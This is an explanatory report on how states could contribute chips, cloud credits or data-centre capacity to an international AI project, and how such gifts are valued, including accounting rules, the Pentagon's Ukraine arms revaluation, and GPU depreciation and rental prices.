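# In-kind contributions of chips and compute to an international AI project

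## Why states might give computing power instead of money

An in-kind contribution is a good, service or right of use that a member of a joint undertaking supplies instead of cash. Large scientific collaborations have long relied on such contributions. For example, the members of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, supply most of its parts this way. Several research groups have now proposed that states develop advanced artificial intelligence together through a common body ("the project"). Computing power is the natural in-kind contribution because it is most of what the project would have to buy.

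Suppose three states start a project and agree to contribute equal shares. One offers cash. Another offers to buy and ship 10,000 accelerators. The third offers the use of a fifth of a large data centre in its own territory for some years.

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. A single accelerator is of little use for building a large model, so engineers wire thousands of them into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one calculation. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, with their power supply and cooling. The second state is therefore giving components, and the project still has to find somewhere to install them. The third state is giving the use of a finished cluster, which it continues to own.

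### Where the money goes

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data. Models have improved fairly reliably as developers enlarged both the model and the data, but enlarging either takes more calculation. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010.

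Their plan, which the International Center for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published in 2024, is for a public laboratory with infrastructure to rival that of the leading private companies by 2026. They asked for 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, and itemised a central estimate of 31.5 billion:

| Item | Billion euros over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" | 13 |
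| Network connections between the chips | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Staff (3,000 people) | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operating costs | 1 |

Hardware and buildings account for 78% of the total. Staff account for 14%, even at an average cost of half a million euros per person per year. Some of the smaller items are rough. For electricity, Juijn and colleagues assume 470 megawatts of equipment at 80% utilisation, a quarter extra for cooling and other overhead, and a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to a little under 0.9 billion euros, not the 1.5 billion they give. Corrections of this size would still leave hardware and buildings as by far the largest cost.

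At the same prices, a gift of bare chips would leave the project to pay much of the cost of using them. Each GB200 holds two accelerators, so the second state's 10,000 accelerators would cost about 325 million euros. The project would have to spend nearly 290 million more to connect and house them.

Those are 2024 prices for a 2026 target, and the target keeps changing. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) extended past growth rates to estimate that a leading cluster would cost $3 billion in 2025 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They estimated that the cost of a single leading training run, excluding salaries, would rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion over the same period. They warn that the method is unreliable and cite other forecasts that are several times higher.

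The *Blueprint* also gives the clearest account of why states would pool the cost of training. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten states that train one model together split a bill that each would otherwise pay in full. The cost of running the finished model, by contrast, grows with the number of users in each country, and each country can pay for its own use.

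### What the proposals ask of members

Abecassis and colleagues, 29 authors who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, address what they call AI bridge powers: countries with real strengths in AI but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They want members to share costs through "funding, distributed in-kind contributions, and licensing arrangements". The structure would be semi-distributed, with a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, and some of the computing spread among members' own sites. A note to the text adds that members could give money, computing infrastructure, data or talent "in calibrated amounts", and receive access and licensing rights to match. How to calibrate a data centre against a team of researchers they leave open. They do want the partnership to use as little computing power as possible that stands in non-member states or belongs to foreign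 owners. A member that offered cloud credits, which are vouchers for a stated amount of a cloud provider's services, would therefore fit badly if the provider were American. (The accelerators in the members' own data centres would in practice be American too, as the *Blueprint* concedes.)

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a quite different membership. Here AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would found the project with eight allies and hold 52% of the equity. The other founders would share 15%, later investors could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Votes and profits would be divided according to equity. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding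 countries, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. The draft treaty in the appendix lets members contribute "via financing and/or in-kind services or products".

Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. As drafted, it has founders invest in proportion to their equity and lets them invest in kind, but it gives no rate for converting a service or product into equity. Suppose the United States paid entirely in hardware and an auditor valued it at a tenth less than claimed. If equity strictly followed the value of contributions, the American share would fall from 52% to just under half.

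The CFG proposals lean towards cash. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, the 2025 sequel to the plan by Juijn and colleagues, proposes that every member be required to contribute money. It adds that countries hosting a computing site could give further support "by financing their own infrastructure", which would in effect be an in-kind contribution.

For about two years these were only proposals. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries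 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over 1 billion euros and a start in the second quarter of 2027.

*Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports 100 million GPU-hours a year of public machine time. This is the only figure for it and comes from an automated news service, so it deserves some caution. A GPU is the most common kind of accelerator, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour, so the total equals about 11,400 accelerators running day and night. If the figure is right, a good part of what these seven states contribute is already in kind.

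EFAI is a joint laboratory, but its billion euros is about a thirtieth of the CFG budget. No joint project of the size that the *Blueprint*, Forethought or CFG proposes exists yet. EFAI also differs from the model that many European researchers have asked for. Before the launch, Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, complained that the Commission was using the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for schemes that bore little resemblance to it. They point out that CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money and concentrates its people and equipment in one place. EFAI differs from CERN in at least one of these respects, because it does not rely only on public money.

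### Why donors like to give machines and projects like to get money

A government that pays into a common fund may see the money go to suppliers abroad. If it builds a data centre at home instead, the money for construction, maintenance and electricity can go to domestic firms. This benefit is limited in Europe because the chips, the most expensive part, come from elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that the very large AI data centres the European Union is trying to attract would still use American chips. Even so, Juijn and colleagues predict that competing national interests, along with the difficulty of finding enough clean electricity in one place, will tempt states to spread the hardware over every participating country.

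Some states also already own supercomputers. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 accelerators, and a government that has paid for such a machine can pledge time on it at little extra cost if it would otherwise be partly idle. Europe's public supercomputers already form a shared network under a body called EuroHPC, which Canada is now joining, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). Parliaments probably also find computing power easier to approve than money, because a data centre at home would still be of some use to voters if the international project failed, and time on an existing computer may need no new appropriation. This is a guess based on how budgets work, and no one has measured it for AI projects.

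For the project, however, cash has the advantage that it can choose one type of accelerator and put them all where it wants, while donated machines come as they are. In 2024 the EuroHPC network had about 32,000 accelerators, which according to Juijn and colleagues included 13,824 Nvidia A100s in one machine, 11,912 AMD MI250Xs in another, and 4,480 of Nvidia's newer H100s in a third, with the rest in small lots. Software tuned for one of these chips needs rework for another, and in a calculation that spans several types, the fast chips tend to wait for the slow ones. The machines are also in different countries, which is a problem because accelerators exchange data constantly during a large training run. Juijn and colleagues therefore consider a site in every member state an unacceptable waste of public money and recommend between one and five campuses.

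Contributed compute may also arrive late. In November 2025 the *Blueprint* counted on five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 accelerators, by 2027, but the Commission only opened the bidding in July 2026. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, described an offer of 10 billion euros of public funding for seven sites, which the Commission hopes will draw another 20 billion from investors. Stan put the money actually committed at about 1 billion. A state that had pledged a fifth of a gigafactory for 2027 would very likely deliver late, and the project could do little about it, whereas a project waiting for cash can borrow.

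Intelsat, which Western states set up in 1964 to run a global satellite system, took cash from its members and still benefited their industries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. Their firms received contracts in proportion to the national investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat remained free to choose its hardware, and members whose firms were not competitive still received satellite service, a share of the earnings and access to the technology.

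The arguments so far suggest that an AI project should probably copy this where it can. But cash helps only if there are chips to buy. When chip makers have sold their output well in advance, 10,000 accelerators that a member already holds may be worth more to the project than the money they cost, because the project can use them immediately. Some members may also be willing to contribute only machines.

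### Who has computing power to give

The *Blueprint* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It also gives a count for October 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI clusters. The count is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of a mix of accelerators.

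| Holder | H100-equivalents, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| The other six G7 countries together | 79,000 |

These totals are surely too low. Juijn and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024. Even if many of those were weaker than an H100, one company should not come close to its whole country's total. The shares are more useful than the absolute numbers, though they would also be wrong if one country's clusters were harder to find out about than another's. The count is also more than a year old, and more clusters have been built since.

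With those reservations, the United States could equip a project by itself. The six other G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) had, on this count, less than a fifth of the 400,000 accelerators that the CFG plan calls for, and the plan's chips would be newer and more powerful than the H100. A project without the United States would therefore depend on new machines rather than those its members already own. If firms build them, Europe's seven gigafactories would add 100,000 or more accelerators each. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. China has more to give than those six G7 countries combined, but export controls affect what it can obtain and what other members could share with it.

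Before any of the three founding states described at the beginning can claim to have contributed its share, they must agree on what value the project should record for 10,000 accelerators, or for a fifth of a data centre, when a newer chip may make either obsolete within a few years. They must also settle who controls the third state's machines, which will stay on its soil and under its laws, where a later government could switch them off. Finally, the second state may need legal permission to send its accelerators to its partners, even if it owns them outright.

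## Chips, cloud credits and data-centre capacity, and how each is priced

To compare 10,000 accelerators or a fifth of a data centre with cash, the project needs to give each a credited value, which is the amount it counts towards the member's agreed share. This value depends on whether the project gets ownership of a machine, a voucher for services or a right to use somebody else's machine. It also depends on which of several legitimate prices the members choose, which can easily halve or double the value.

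### What the project gets

A state that ships accelerators transfers legal ownership of them, so the project can install them where it likes, resell them or run them until they fail. But before it can train anything, the project has to connect and house them, which in the CFG budget costs almost 90% as much as the chips. Energy and other operating costs add another 19% over three years, and engineers' pay is extra. If the building is finished late, the chips lose value while they sit in storage.

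With cloud credits, the project doesn't need to find a building or engineers, because the provider already has both. It can start as soon as the provider has machines free. But credits usually expire, and only one provider accepts them. That provider also sets the prices, so $10 million in credits buys less computing if it raises its rates. Credits also don't guarantee a cluster unless the agreement reserves one, because the provider may have promised its large clusters to other customers.

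When the credits run out, the project has to pay the same provider or move its data and software elsewhere. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) think vouchers can help smaller AI firms, but warn that public voucher schemes risk simply subsidising incumbent companies and do nothing to reduce dependence on those companies' suppliers. Dependence is a bigger concern for a multinational project, because a voucher from one member's cloud company would make the other members dependent on that company too.

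A capacity share is the right to use a stated part of a data centre for a stated period. The project gets a working cluster with people to run it, but only for as long as the owner keeps paying for electricity, replacing broken parts and honouring the agreement, and the project owns nothing at the end. The wording also matters, because a fifth of a site with 100,000 accelerators could mean 20,000 of them all year or all 100,000 for 73 days. Both come to 175 million accelerator-hours, but only the second would let the project train a model that needs the whole site.

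*In-kind Contribution Methodology*, a guide by Biljesko, Davidovic and colleagues for European research consortia set up under EU law, separates gifts that transfer ownership from gifts that only make a facility available. Without a transfer of ownership, the consortium records the gift as both revenue and an equal cost, so its assets do not change. A project that received mainly capacity shares could therefore report billions in contributions while owning almost nothing.

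### Six prices for one accelerator

Suppose a state bought an accelerator two years ago for $35,000, expected to use it for five years, and now gives it to the project. The figures below are invented, but the spread between them is roughly realistic.

| Price | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | What the donor paid | $35,000 |
| Net book value | Purchase cost less the depreciation recorded so far | $21,000 |
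| Replacement cost | What the same or an equivalent item costs today | $15,000 to $32,000 |
| Fair value | What willing parties would agree on the date of the gift | $18,000 |
| List price | The seller's published price for a new one, before discounts | $40,000 |
| Donor's marginal cost | What the donor loses by giving it away | $0 to $18,000 |

Net book value depends on the donor's own estimate of the chip's useful life. A $35,000 chip written down evenly over five years loses $7,000 a year and is valued at $21,000 after two years. If the donor assumed six years instead, the value would be $23,333, so a donor can raise the stated value of its contribution by assuming a longer life. Replacement cost has a range because "the same or an equivalent item" can mean the old model, if anyone still sells it, or the share of a newer, faster chip needed to do the same work. The donor's marginal cost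 is zero if the chip was idle and had no buyer. If the donor could have sold it, the cost is the sale price it gave up.

All of these prices are valid, but they measure different things. Purchase cost measures what the donor spent, and marginal cost measures what it gives up now. A project that treats gifts and cash as interchangeable should mostly care how much cash a gift saves it. Fair value comes closest to measuring that for a machine the project would otherwise have bought.

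Biljesko and colleagues recommend different evidence of value for different kinds of contribution. If a member buys something for the consortium, the invoice gives the value. If it lends standard equipment, the consortium can look up the market price of a similar service. For a specialised instrument that nobody rents out, the members have to negotiate a value under common rules. Under this scheme, new accelerators are valued by invoice and time on an ordinary cluster by market price, while a national supercomputer with an unusual mix of chips may well need a negotiated value. The guide adds that even an invoice can overstate or understate what a contribution is worth.

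### How the Pentagon mispriced $6.2 billion of arms

The best-documented dispute over such prices concerns weapons. A US law of 1961 lets the president send arms from military stocks to a foreign country in an emergency, up to a limit that is normally $100 million a year. Congress raised the limit to $11 billion for fiscal 2022 and $14.5 billion for fiscal 2023 so that the president could arm Ukraine. Every shipment counts against the limit, so the Department of Defense (DoD) has to value each truck and missile. The project would do similar arithmetic each time a member delivered part of its share.

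Until March 2023, the U.S. armed services valued weapons at replacement cost. New weapons tend to cost more than the old ones they replace, so this used up the limit too quickly. The Defense Department's comptroller then told the services to use net book value for vehicles and other lasting equipment, and the average price paid for the stock, without depreciation, for ammunition and missiles. The overvaluation was $2.6 billion for fiscal 2022 and $3.6 billion for fiscal 2023, according to the transcript of a June 2023 department briefing, *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*. The correction let the president send another $6.2 billion of arms under the same limits. The department said the error had not held back any shipment.

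The new method caused its own problems, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, described a year later. GAO's *Ukraine Assistance* (2024) gives the example of a cargo truck that the military bought in 2012 for $403,494, and whose value ranged from zero to $497,562 depending on the method. One part of the department sent ten vehicles that it valued at $7.05 million, although their net book value was zero. Officials defended such figures by arguing that a value of zero would in theory let them send unlimited numbers of old vehicles, which they doubted Congress had intended.

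As a compromise, the Army recorded every armoured vehicle of one type at the average book value, $461,000, which broke the department's own rules. Individual book values ranged from zero to about $1.3 million, with 37% of the vehicles at zero, and the Army did not know in advance which ones it would send. Using the average is quick and roughly fair over a large shipment. However, a donor that knows which machines are the oldest could send those first and still record the average.

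Beyond the $6.2 billion in corrections, one part of the department had found almost $2 billion in overvaluation by April 2024, and another had found $119 million. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Revaluation of the Support Provided to Ukraine* (2024) checked a sample of the revalued items and found them still too high by $1.9 billion. These findings may overlap, so adding them together could count some of the overvaluation twice. Much of the problem was poor record-keeping. GAO estimated that the supporting documents were not enough to verify about 61% of the recorded values.

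GAO traced part of the confusion to the law, which defines value as acquisition cost with appropriate adjustments for condition and market value. The law does not explain how to make the adjustments or what the limit is for. Defence officials told GAO that the choice of method depended on the limit's purpose. Replacement cost might be right if Congress wanted to track the money needed to restock, and fair value might be better if it wanted taxpayers to know what the arms were worth. Congress has still not decided. In September 2026 GAO listed five of its seven recommendations to the department as open. The appropriations law for fiscal 2026 only requires the government to report values at acquisition cost in certain cases.

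The DoD Inspector General (2025) reported that Congress provided $39.3 billion to make up for gifts of equipment, munitions and services recorded at $31.8 billion, or 24% more than their recorded value. Replacing donated accelerators could easily cost less than their book value, because a given amount of computing power tends to get cheaper. A project that copied the Pentagon's rule because it gave lower figures for trucks could therefore end up valuing chips above their replacement cost.

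Book value would also undervalue old supercomputers. A member would earn nothing for contributing a machine it had fully written off, even if the machine still did useful work. The member would probably keep it, and the project would miss out on cheap computing power.

### What the accounting standards settle

The main international accounting rules for gifts to public bodies are in *IPSAS 47* (2024), a revenue standard from the International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB). It applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026. A body that receives goods without paying for them must record them at their current value on the date it gains control of them, regardless of what the donor paid or the value in the donor's books. The recipient records the cost of delivery and installation separately, so the project would record a shipment of chips at full value even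 if it had to spend nearly as much again to house them.

Control means being able to use a thing, or direct its use, and to keep others from using it. An announcement does not give control. In the IPSASB's example, a school that has burned down cannot record an asset when the government announces that it will pay to rebuild it. If the gift depends on an agreement, the school has to wait until it could enforce the agreement. By this test, the project could not record a minister's promise of a fifth of a future gigafactory as an asset. Even a signed promise from a sovereign state might be hard to enforce.

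The same standard deals with sales in which the seller keeps a right to buy the goods back. The buyer does not gain control of the goods, even if it holds them, and the deal counts as a lease or a loan. The rule covers sales, but the same reasoning applies to a state that gives accelerators and keeps the right to recall them. That state has in substance lent the chips, so crediting it with their full purchase price would be far too generous.

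The IPSASB is much less strict about services, because a body can choose whether to record those it receives free of charge. Two projects with identical capacity shares could therefore correctly publish very different totals. A right to use particular machines for a fixed period might instead count as a lease, which a separate standard covers.

*IPSAS 47* excludes contributions from owners. Under Forethought's proposal, members would hold equity with voting and profit rights, so their contributions would probably fall outside the standard. Even where the standard applies, it governs only the project's published accounts, so members could agree on a different rule for credited value. GAO's experience suggests they should consider doing so, because balance-sheet values did not suit the Pentagon's limit.

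In-kind amounts need checking whatever the pricing rule, but Biljesko and colleagues report that auditors are reluctant to vouch for them. When the donor keeps ownership, the consortium's auditors have no contract with the donor and cannot inspect its books. The guide's solution is for the donor's own auditors, or outside ones that it appoints, to carry out checks agreed by both sides. These auditors report their factual findings but give no overall assurance that the value is right. That may be acceptable between research institutes, but it looks weak for a project in which a few percentage points could decide who holds a majority.

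### Who sets the price of a cloud credit

The donor usually sets the stated value of cloud credits. Davies and Vipra describe the US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, as aiming to give American researchers access to world-class computing. Companies contributed alongside public agencies, with Nvidia announcing $30 million of technology and Microsoft $20 million of credits for its Azure cloud. The companies supplied these figures themselves, but their accuracy mattered little because no donor received votes or equity in return. Inflating a figure would have made the company look more generous without hurting anyone else, whereas in a project with shares it would reduce every other member's influence.

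The announced amount also doesn't show how many credits are used. If researchers leave a third of the credits unspent at the expiry date, a $20 million pledge has delivered about $13 million of services at the provider's prices. *Implementing IPSAS* (2024), a training guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that a body should count a payment of uncertain size only to the extent that a large later reversal is very unlikely. The project could apply this rule to credits, or go further and count them only when it spends them.

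The provider's list price is a poor measure of what a credit is worth, because large customers negotiate discounts and prices differ between providers. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a study of demand for Europe's gigafactories, notes that the newer companies specialising in AI computing often charge comparatively little. The IFAC guide, in a passage on how to divide a payment between several promises, warns that a list price should not be presumed to be the value of a good or service, and it prefers prices that people have actually paid. If the project could rent the same machines for half the list price, crediting the donor with the list price would count the contribution at twice its value.

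### The gigafactory terms

The European Union has already had to decide what a government should get for helping to fund a private data centre. Its planned gigafactories will belong to consortia that sell computing, and the public will receive a share of the capacity. The terms below come from guidance that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body responsible for Europe's shared supercomputers, gave governments before the call for bids. The official call takes precedence where the two differ.

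A consortium can choose between two kinds of public support. In the first, public funders pay up front towards the computing equipment: processors, memory, storage, networking, racks, software, and the cooling and power systems attached to the racks. The building and general utilities do not qualify. In the second, called offtake, they buy guaranteed access time and pay in instalments, typically over five years. Either way, the Union and the host country receive a percentage of the computing capacity for five years.

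The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking makes the two options financially equivalent by adjusting for the cost of capital, the average return that a project's lenders and investors require. At an assumed 10% a year, $100 million today is worth the same as five payments of $26.4 million at the end of each year. Those payments total $132 million, so a project that simply added them up would credit a donor paying in instalments with about a third more than one paying upfront, for a contribution of equal value. With the same adjustment, a pledge to provide $20 million of computing capacity at the end of each of the next five years is worth about $76 million today, not $100 million.

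The host country should at least match the Union's contribution, which is capped at 17% of the cost of eligible equipment. If both paid 17%, public money would cover about a third of the computer, but a smaller share of the whole investment, because somebody else pays for the building. In the CFG budget, chips and networking make up 18 billion of the 24.5 billion euros of capital costs, so a third of their cost is about a quarter of the total. The Union and host country would pay slightly more than that, since EuroHPC counts some cooling and power equipment as part of the computer. The guidance does not fix the public share of capacity, but on these figures a quarter would be a fair return and a third would be a bargain, even before counting the electricity bill.

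It does address the risk that the owner fails to perform. A consortium must commit to every publicly funded phase of construction, and would probably face penalties or lose the contract if it did not finish. A consortium that wants offtake money in advance must provide a bank guarantee. An AI project could require the same of a member that pledges capacity, although penalties are easier to collect from a company than from a government.

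Sieker's doubts about demand also matter for pricing. Only a few leading AI developers need such large sites, and in October 2025 he counted one of them in Europe, the French company Mistral. If a gigafactory stood half empty, donating the idle half would cost its owner little more than the electricity. Valuing the donation at construction cost would greatly overstate what the owner gave up. It would also overstate the market value if the idle machines had pushed rental prices down.

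### One hundred million dollars, given three ways

The gap between these prices is easiest to see per hour of computing. The following example uses round numbers for illustration, not quoted prices. An accelerator costs $35,000, close to the CFG price. Its share of the network costs $13,000, and its share of the building, cooling and power equipment costs $17,000. Electricity and other running costs are 25 cents per hour of use. If the accelerator works 80% of the time for five years, or 35,040 hours, the total cost is about $2.10 per hour of use. This leaves out staff and writes off the building in five years, although most buildings last much longer. The credits are assumed to have a list price of $6 per hour.

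| Gift recorded at $100 million | Accelerator-hours | Further cost to the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2,857 accelerators at purchase cost | 100 million | $111 million |
| Capacity at the owner's full cost | 47.5 million | None |
| Cloud credits at list price | 16.7 million | None |

The chips supply 100 million hours, but the project has to spend $86 million to connect and house them and $25 million to run them. With that $111 million it could have obtained about 52.5 million hours elsewhere at full cost. The gift therefore adds 47.5 million hours, the same as the capacity share. This equal result follows from the assumptions, and in practice the choice would depend on things like whether the project has a site ready. The last hours from the chips would also come from five-year-old machines.

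The credits deliver about a third as many hours. If the provider's full cost is also $2.10 per hour, it spends $35 million on a gift that the project records at $100 million. If the machines would otherwise have been idle, it spends about $4 million. Doubling the list price would halve the hours without changing the gift's recorded value.

The project could avoid much of this by asking members to pledge computing hours instead of dollars. A member might pledge 20 million hours on a named type of accelerator, in connected blocks of at least 10,000 chips, to be delivered before a set date. Members would still need a dollar value to compare those hours with cash, but they could take it from recent rental contracts. The donor could then no longer change the size of its gift by changing its list prices.

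### When the donor's own company makes the chips

The hardest gift to price is accelerators from a country whose own company makes them and sells them for several times their production cost. The United States, home of Nvidia, is the obvious candidate. If production costs a quarter of the price, a gift of chips with a market price of $100 million costs $25 million to make.

Suppose this country gives the 2,857 chips from the example, two other members give $100 million each in cash, and all three have equal shares. The project spends $111 million of the cash on housing and running the donated chips, and the remaining $89 million on buying, housing and running about 1,210 more. Of that $89 million, $42 million goes to the same company for the chips, nearly $32 million of which is profit. The donated chips cost $25 million to produce, so the company's country ends up about $7 million ahead,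 while each of its partners has spent $100 million.

This argument for crediting the $25 million production cost holds only if the company could make the extra chips without turning away other customers. If it has already sold its whole output, it could have sold each donated chip for $35,000. The gift then costs the country $100 million in lost sales, and the project's later order brings no extra profit because another buyer would have taken those chips. Production cost also leaves out the years of research behind the design. There is a loose precedent for using it in US law. GAO notes that when the government sends a foreign country newly procured arms, their legal value is the contract or production cost.

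A rule that credited chips at production cost would be easy to get around. A country credited with only $25 million for its chips could sell them for $100 million and contribute the cash instead. This would work only if buyers were willing to pay $100 million. If they weren't, the chips' fair value would also be below $100 million, because fair value, unlike production cost, changes with the market.

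A dominant seller can still keep its price high by limiting what it sells, and a gift lets it supply extra chips without offering its other customers a discount. To avoid crediting too much for the gift, the project could use the lowest price that a comparable large buyer had recently paid. It could also cap the credit at what a rival supplier would charge for the same computing power, and keep the right to refuse the gift and ask for cash. The company would have to show its sales contracts to an independent auditor, which it might well resist. Even then, the chip-making country would give up less than its partners whenever its factories had spare capacity. The partners may accept this, since at a fair price the project still gets $100 million of hardware it would otherwise have to buy.

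## How fast AI chips lose value

The price members agree on when a chip is donated may be badly wrong two years later. The chip can break, its owner can write down its book value, or a newer chip can do the same work for less. Much of the public argument over how long a chip "lasts" comes from confusing these three events, even though a chip can work perfectly when it is worth very little and can still earn good money after its owner has written it down to zero.

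### Few chips wear out

The most often quoted failure figure comes from Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unplanned stoppages and traced 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults work out at about nine a year per hundred chips. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that this does not mean 9% of chips fail permanently each year. Meta was counting interruptions, and most memory errors go away once the chip stops using the damaged row of memory and restarts.

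Recorded replacement rates are much lower. Operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced 0.36% of their A100s and 0.82% of their H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements among 608 cards in 146 days, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. At that rate, the second state's 10,000 accelerators would need about 400 replacements in five years. Even at the misread rate of 9%, more than 60% of the originals would still be working by then.

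The stoppages are still a nuisance, because one fault can halt a calculation that spans the whole cluster. Meta had a stoppage about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have one every five hours, and the project would need engineers who can restart the run quickly.

Cloud companies have mostly retired old chips for other reasons. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years. In August 2025, Nvidia also dropped support for the V100's generation in the new version of CUDA, the software programmers use to run its chips. A donated chip may therefore still work after its manufacturer stops supporting it.

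### How owners write chips off

In January 2020, Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three years to four. Google and Microsoft followed, and by 2024 all three were using six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). They made these changes before most of their AI spending, based largely on experience with ordinary servers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has since given a range of five to six years for its cloud equipment, which suggests that the company no longer assumes six years for all its equipment.

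The smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, write them off over different periods. CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. With equal write-offs each year, a three-year-old chip would be valued at 50% of its purchase price in CoreWeave's books, 40% in Lambda's and 25% in Nebius's. A project that accepted net book value would therefore credit CoreWeave's home country with twice as much as Nebius's for the same chip.

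Assuming a longer life for a machine also makes a company look more profitable, because it spreads the cost over more years. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market, thinks the largest technology companies are exploiting this. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) recounts his estimate that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive.

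Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not convinced that the assumed lives are unreasonable, but sees a problem in how companies correct them. A company that changes its estimate does not restate earlier years. Suppose a company assumes that a $35,000 chip will last six years and has written it down to $17,500 after three, then decides that it will last only four years in total. The company charges the remaining $17,500 to the fourth year. A donor that gave the chip away just before the correction would claim $17,500 for a chip with one year left.

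Loan terms may not be good evidence of how fast chips lose value, even though lenders have their own money at risk. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders accepted a schedule that writes off the chips' value in equal yearly amounts, reaching zero after six years. But lenders to neoclouds often rely on a customer who has signed for several years, so they care more about that customer's ability to pay than about the chip's value in year six.

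### What an H100 has rented for

Rents are the best public evidence of what a working chip is worth. The longest price history here is in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent. The firm has surveyed the prices of one-year contracts since 2023. It also publishes a composite of contract prices and the rates that cloud companies post, which gives the largest clouds the most weight.

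| Period | One-year H100 contracts, middle half of prices, per hour | Composite, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | None |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
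| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | None |

The middle of the contract range fell 44%, from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. The composite fell further, by 57% from late 2023, and did not reflect the recovery. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that cloud companies often leave their posted rates unchanged for months and adjust them only after the contract market has moved. By February 2026, chips at those rates had sold out, so the composite was partly based on prices at which nobody could rent chips.

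SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery to a surge in the use of AI, especially agents that do long tasks on their own. Supply also tightened as the price of some memory chips rose four- or fivefold in a year, server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in component costs, and some operators delayed building new clusters. Customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

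Measures of H100 rent for the autumn of 2026 disagree, though less than they seem to. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn priced the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. In mid-October, completed rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which also lists the firm's chip rents, showed the H100 at $3.10 on 21 November. Silicon Data's figure the previous December was $2.10. Rents clearly rose a lot during the year, but a donor could still value its gift more than a quarter higher by using advertised rates instead of completed rentals.

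The shortage may already be easing. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that the supply of GPUs had "gone to zero". Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and brokers told the outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had committed to rent. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its rate for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic handed chips back.

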